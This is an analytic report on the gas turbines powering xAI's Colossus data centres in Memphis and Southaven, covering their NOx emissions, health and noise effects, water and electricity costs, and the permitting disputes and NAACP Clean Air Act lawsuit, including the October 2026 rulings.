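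The study estimates that turbines without catalysts emit 0.93 ± 0.18 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 13 uncontrolled turbines among the first 27 would emit about 2,800 tons in a year at full output, well above the NAACP's estimate of 1,700 tons for all 27. The court estimates may therefore be too low for each hour of operation, even though they assume the turbines run continuously. One weakness of the satellite figure is that it depends on when turbines arrived rather than on metered output.

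*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) compares hourly readings from 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the previous two years, which removes much of the effect of season and traffic. It identifies a pollution hotspot that crosses the state line. Both satellite studies measure the gas in the whole column of air above the ground, which only roughly indicates the concentration at street level.

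### Has anyone measured harm to health?

These studies measured pollution rather than illness, and the estimates of harm to health are predictions. The most detailed comes from EmPower Analytics Group, in work that the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned and described in *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). EmPower modelled the 41 permanent turbines planned for Southaven and predicted health damages of $30 million to $44 million a year, including the cost of early deaths, asthma and missed school days. Fine particles could rise by 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in some communities, about 6 percent of the annual limit that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set in 2024. Whitehaven and Southaven are among the places with the largest predicted increases.

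The estimate excludes the temporary fleet, which can emit far more NOx. According to the Memphis Flyer, Jaricus Whitlock of the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told a public hearing that the permanent plant could meet all air quality standards. He and EmPower could both be right, because fine particles harm health even below the legal limit.

Some residents believe the turbines have already made them ill. Alexis Humphreys, who lives in Boxtown, had a severe asthma attack in July 2025, her first in 15 years. Austin Dalgo, a doctor in South Memphis, told Chow he would not be surprised if some patients' breathing problems were "directly related" to the turbines. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that Krystal Polk, who has asthma, emptied a family home across the street from the plant in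 Southaven. Nitrogen dioxide aggravates asthma, so the turbines could have contributed, but nobody can trace an individual attack to one source. Researchers would need to compare medical records from before and after the turbines arrived, and from similar places farther away. NCRC's *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk’s xAI Economic Growth Claims* reports that Memphis Community Against Pollution, a local group, has raised $250,000 for an independent environmental study.

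### Noise

The noise in Colonial Hills is easier to attribute. In *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, Gaffney compares it to a plane that is always taking off and reports that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. Taylor Logsdon's children say the noise keeps them awake, but Logsdon, who bought a house there for $79,000, doubts the family could afford to move.

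On 8 June 2026 Logsdon and two other residents sued xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech for damages over the noise. Others described migraines and ringing ears in CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*, which also reported the local mayor's advice to "consider selling." Selling would do little to help owners if the noise has lowered the value of their homes.

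### Water

Memphis draws its drinking water from an aquifer beneath the city, and data centres can use large amounts of water for cooling. In 2024 xAI promised to build an $80 million plant that would clean waste water for itself and its industrial neighbours, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and the steelmaker Nucor. Sarah Houston, who runs the nonprofit Protect Our Aquifer, called it a "huge step in the right direction" but asked who would keep the plant running if xAI left.

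In March 2026 Gwynne Shotwell of SpaceX said at the White House that the company's recycling plants would protect about 4.7 billion gallons of water a year, or nearly 13 million a day. On 9 April Musk announced that Colossus 2 had to come before the recycling work. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats said company representatives told the Democrats' staff in early June that the delay would last four months. About two weeks later, Mayor Young said work could resume as late as March 2027. A spoken promise is hard to enforce, and McGowen of MLGW had said in 2024 that xAI was "verbally on the hook" for the plant.

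### Electricity bills

While xAI generated its own power, other customers did not have to pay for its power plants. Connecting Colossus 2 to the TVA grid could change that, though it would not necessarily raise their bills.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $8 billion a year and sells 160 terawatt-hours, so its fixed cost is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new one-gigawatt load running all year adds 8.8 terawatt-hours of sales. If existing plants and lines can serve it, the fixed cost falls to 4.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility must spend an extra $600 million a year on new plants, the fixed cost rises to 5.1 cents. If all customers pay the same price, the new load raises the fixed cost they pay per kilowatt-hour only when it adds more than about $440 million a year to the utility's fixed costs.

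Household bills would be more likely to rise if the data centre received a discount. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP against xAI, argues that utilities often give such discounts and recover the cost of new capacity from households. Another risk is that the data centre's demand falls after the utility has built capacity to meet it. Anthropic can end its contract for the computers on 90 days' notice, while a power plant takes decades to pay off.

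xAI is paying for some of the equipment. It spent $35 million on a substation for Colossus 1, according to Fortune (2025), and is also paying for the new connection at Colossus 2. That keeps those costs off other customers' bills but does not cover new generation. TVA has promised to keep power reliable and affordable, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reports. Without knowing the connection's capacity, which TVA had not disclosed, or the price xAI pays, outsiders cannot work out the effect on bills.

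On 4 March 2026, at the White House event where Shotwell spoke, AI leaders signed a pledge that households would not bear utility bill increases. To keep that promise, xAI would have to pay the full cost of serving Colossus 2, including any new power plants. TVA sets its own rates, so the terms of its contract with MZX Tech will matter more to customers than the pledge.

### Taxes, jobs and fairness

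Property tax is the best-documented benefit to Memphis. Shelby County lost more people in 2024 than any other US county, and Tennessee has no income tax to make up for lost revenue. Chow cites an estimate that xAI will pay the city $25 million or more a year, and the company did not ask for a property tax abatement. Electrolux had received $188 million in subsidies for the factory xAI now uses, but announced after six years that it would close the factory and cut 500 jobs.

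EmPower's predicted health damages are larger than that tax estimate of $25 million a year, so the taxes may not be enough to offset the pollution. The comparison is rough because the damages cover a wide region but only the permanent turbines, while the tax estimate leaves out anything the counties and Southaven collect.

Bobby White of the Greater Memphis Chamber told Chow that the project would be "tremendously beneficial to the city". White pointed to other companies moving to the area, xAI's promise to pay for renovations at four schools, and the Megapacks, which can support the grid at peak times. The job gains are harder to verify, and data centres generally employ far fewer people than factories of the same size. The Chamber also has a stake in the project, as xAI is its biggest investor. xAI's name is on the Chamber's main conference room.

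Opponents see a familiar pattern in which Black neighbourhoods get the pollution and other people get most of the benefit. Dalgo argues that nobody would have allowed the turbines beside St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, also in Memphis. In xAI's defence, it was looking for an empty factory with power and gas nearby, and the site was already zoned for industry, as ProPublica notes. But such sites are common around Boxtown because companies built plants there for much of the last century. The fairness argument does not depend on xAI's motives, because people who already breathe dirty air have more to lose from each new source of pollution.

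In response, Young proposed spending a quarter of xAI's city property taxes within five miles of its data centres. On the $25 million estimate, that would be about $6 million a year for roads, housing and other repairs. Colonial Hills is beside the largest group of turbines, but its residents have no claim on that money because they live outside Memphis.

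## Did regulators keep pace with the turbines?

To limit air pollution, the Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major stationary source. The Memphis area officially meets federal air standards, and in such areas a plant like Southaven's counts as major if it could emit 250 tons a year of any regulated pollutant. The first 27 turbines there could emit almost seven times that much NOx. A separate threshold of 10 tons a year applies to any single hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde.

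An applicant for a major-source permit must show by modelling that the plant will not push the air past a federal limit, and the public must have a chance to comment. The plant must also use the "best available control technology", meaning the largest cut in each pollutant that the permitting agency considers achievable for that plant, given cost and energy use. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) suggests what such a review could have changed. xAI's consultant reported 25 parts per million of NOx in the exhaust of the larger trailer-mounted turbines, while xAI's permit application assumed 2 parts per million for the smaller model with a catalyst.

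These permits apply only to stationary sources. Cars, trains and bulldozers are mobile sources, and their manufacturers have to meet separate standards. Federal rules also have a category for "nonroad engines", which includes portable engines that stay in one place for no more than 12 months. xAI and state officials used similar reasoning to treat turbines on trailers as mobile, and therefore exempt from the permits for up to a year. But as the NAACP points out, the EPA's standards for stationary turbines cover any turbine that does not propel itself while working, even one "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

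### The county permit in Memphis

The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held in 2024 that xAI's temporary turbines did not need permits. It never made clear which exemption applied, according to a July 2026 letter from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

On 3 January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, six of which appeared to be in use already. The county took 180 days to issue it, until 2 July, about two months longer than the 122 days Musk says xAI took to build the whole data centre. If xAI had applied on 1 May 2024 and waited 180 days for the permit, it could not have started the turbines until 28 October, eight weeks after the date Musk gave for the full cluster.

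A permit for all 35 turbines would probably have taken longer, because together they were a major source. The 15 that xAI kept did not qualify as one, because the company's affiliate calculated that they would emit 9.5 tons of formaldehyde a year, just under the 10-ton threshold.

According to the House letter, the fleet grew to 35 turbines between June 2025 and March 2026. These dates cannot be right, because the Southern Environmental Law Center had already found 35 turbines in the spring of 2025, and the letter cites a newspaper article from that April. Both years are probably one too late, since the additions fit the period from June 2024 to March 2025.

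In June 2025 the NAACP warned xAI that it would sue over Colossus 1. The county issued the permit 15 days later, and by the end of the summer the site was running on permitted turbines and TVA power. By then xAI had begun installing turbines in Mississippi.

### The count in Southaven

On 25 July 2025 Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, emailed MDEQ about plans to run temporary turbines in Southaven before the company had an air permit. He described this as "allowed". Jaricus Whitlock of MDEQ agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. Whitlock also "implored" xAI to keep emissions of NOx and fine particles low, but set no limit. Mayo's email had not given the number, size or emissions of the turbines, so MDEQ granted the exemption without knowing how many it would cover.

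The table compares the number on site, according to court filings, with what xAI's consultant had told MDEQ.

| Date | Turbines on site | What the consultant had told MDEQ |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | At least 3 | 16 planned |
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | 16 planned |
| 6 September 2025 | 18 | 17 planned |
| 10 September 2025 | 18 | 18 planned |
| Early January 2026 | At least 27 | 27 planned |
| 9 May 2026 | 57 | – |
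| June 2026 | At least 60 | – |

The discrepancies in 2025 were small, and the consultant later sent MDEQ the arrival dates that show them. The fleet grew much faster in the spring of 2026, when xAI added 30 turbines in less than seven weeks.

Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, gives a total of 69 turbines. The House letter, based on exhibits from mid-July, supports only "at least 60". A total of 69 by July is still plausible, because the plant's reported capacity rose by 330 MW between June and July, about what nine more of the largest turbines would add.

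While the fleet was growing, the EPA rejected the reasoning behind the exemption. In its 15 January 2026 rule on turbine emission standards, the agency wrote that it had always treated turbines as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable". It warned that exempting them could leave them "subject to no emission standards at all". Since this was already the EPA's practice, xAI could have known of its view before January. The rule did not order any particular plant to shut down, and MDEQ continued to exempt the turbines.

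The day after the EPA published its rule, MDEQ released a draft permit for the 41 permanent turbines. Mississippi approved it on 10 March, about eight months after xAI applied and within the one year the Clean Air Act allows. The permit did not cover any of the temporary turbines.

The first of those turbines had arrived on 1 August 2025 and were due to leave a year later. By then the permanent plant was behind schedule, and MDEQ let some of the temporary turbines stay five more months, Lin reports. Under an agreement reached in July 2026, xAI must remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027. The state's 12-month limit applied to each machine rather than to the site, so a "temporary" power plant could operate for almost two years. xAI told a court in October that "nearly a dozen" turbines had been removed, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

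### NAACP v. X.AI

The Clean Air Act also lets private parties enforce it through citizen suits. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference gave the required 60 days' notice and sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026. They want the turbines to stop until xAI has permits and proper pollution controls, and they want penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation, which would go to the US Treasury.

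The maximum fine for a single continuous violation from 1 August 2025 to 1 December 2026 would be about $61 million. Anthropic pays xAI that much for its computers every day and a half. The court could find several violations a day, which would raise the maximum, but an order to stop the turbines would still threaten xAI much more than the fines. On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut down the turbines while the case continued.

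xAI's main defence is that it had written approval from MDEQ. It also argues that the NAACP has no standing to sue, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. In its October brief, xAI pointed out that the area officially meets federal air standards, and cited monitoring and modelling to argue that the turbines would not change that. The NAACP counters that recent readings in both counties exceed the ozone limit. Both can be right, because an area's official status can lag behind its readings. But even a plant in an area with clean air needs a permit if it is a major source.

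#### The national security claim

On 15 June the federal government asked Judge Debra Brown for permission to join the case and then dismiss it. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) calls Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security". It relies on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that Grok is one of only three models suitable for critical work on classified networks and that it helped US forces hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley warned that a shortage of power or computing capacity would prevent the military from using and improving Grok.

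Laura Thoms of Earthjustice called the government's move a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies" in ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. Stanley's account is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs every turbine in Southaven. xAI told the appeals court that its facilities there also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so if power ran short, xAI could in principle cut commercial work before military work.

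The Department of Justice told Brown that the court had no role in reviewing its reasons, so its legal argument did not depend on the military's needs. The Clean Air Act gives the government a right to intervene in citizen suits, and the department argued that this must include a right to end them, because the Constitution gives the executive the power to enforce federal law. It compared the Act with the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue over fraud against the government and expressly allows the government to dismiss their cases. That comparison also helps the NAACP, since it suggests that Congress grants such a power explicitly when it intends to.

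In June, the EPA told reporters that it was not a party to the dispute, but in July the Department of Justice corrected an "apparent mistake" by adding that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin also backed the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*).

#### The October rulings

On 19 October, Brown allowed the government to join the case but found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would let it dismiss the suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). In her view, Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state officials decline to enforce the law.

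On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she held the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi's air plan adopts. MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that view did not bind the court. Brown found citizen suits constitutional because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reports that she upheld the NAACP's right under the Act to bring the case.

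A judge deciding a motion to dismiss asks whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would be a violation. Brown has therefore not found xAI liable, ordered any turbine to stop or set a penalty. But she has rejected xAI's main legal defence, and the company does not seem to dispute that it ran dozens of large turbines without air permits. The harder questions may now be whether to shut them down and how much xAI should pay. MDEQ's letter could still help xAI on the penalty, because judges can consider good-faith efforts to comply when they set one.

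The government had already appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, on 18 September, arguing that Brown's delay amounted to a denial of its request. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case because she had not yet ruled, and Brown later found the appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

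An appeal against an actual ruling could go differently. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges raised concerns that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven disagreed, but one of their three main reasons was that the government supported that suit, and it opposes this one. Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, lists no ruling after 30 October.

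### Why the turbines ran without permits

xAI brought in turbines faster than regulators could have permitted them. It had 18 in Southaven within a month, while the permit for the permanent plant took about eight months. But the temporary turbines had no permits because officials in both Tennessee and Mississippi had decided they didn't need them, not because permitting was slow. Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality reached that decision in four days.

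Unclear rules are a better explanation for the first year. Mississippi's list of 15 exemptions includes "mobile sources", and a local official could have thought that a turbine on a trailer was one. That reading was doubtful even then, because the list contains no exemption for temporary equipment and the federal definition of a stationary turbine already covered machines mounted on vehicles. Confusion is a much less convincing excuse after the EPA's statement in January 2026, and at least 33 of the turbines arrived after it.

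By then, regulators lagged mainly because they chose not to act. When a state fails to enforce the Act, the EPA can issue orders, seek penalties and go to court to block construction, according to the Department of Justice's own motion. The EPA instead backed an attempt to end the NAACP's case. MDEQ could also have acted sooner, since xAI says the removal schedule they agreed in July 2026 is enforceable. Mississippi's leaders had an economic reason to hold back. Governor Tate Reeves wrote that shutting down the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy".

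xAI and MDEQ have a reasonable answer to some of this. The Clean Air Act gives states a leading role in issuing permits. xAI asked the state before it brought in the turbines, received a written answer and gave MDEQ details when the agency requested them. It also went through the full permit process for the permanent plant. MDEQ still maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules. It would be harsh to fine a company heavily for relying on its regulator's written advice, and companies would have less reason to ask for such advice in future.

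This defence is strongest for the first 18 turbines. It is much weaker for those that arrived in the spring of 2026, when xAI more than doubled the fleet despite the EPA's statement and the NAACP's warning of a lawsuit. MDEQ's original letter also did not approve a plant of any particular size.

### Wider responses

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Musk in July 2026 that "we may need a moratorium on data centers" if Congress does not set limits on their effects. Pallone also pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the Clean Air Act. A future administration could therefore sue as late as 2032 over turbines that xAI removes in 2027.

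The Department of Justice's argument could weaken enforcement well beyond Memphis. Other environmental laws, including the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, also allow citizen suits. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, concludes that the same logic could apply to other statutes and that the question could soon reach the Supreme Court. If the government wins, people who live near a plant could lose their main way to enforce these laws when regulators side with its owner.

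State legislatures have concentrated on the grid and electricity bills. Texas's Senate Bill 6 (2025) requires new users of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. Oregon's House Bill 3546 (2025) puts large data centres in a separate rate class, so that other customers do not pay for serving them. Neither law changes the rules on when a turbine on a trailer needs an air permit.
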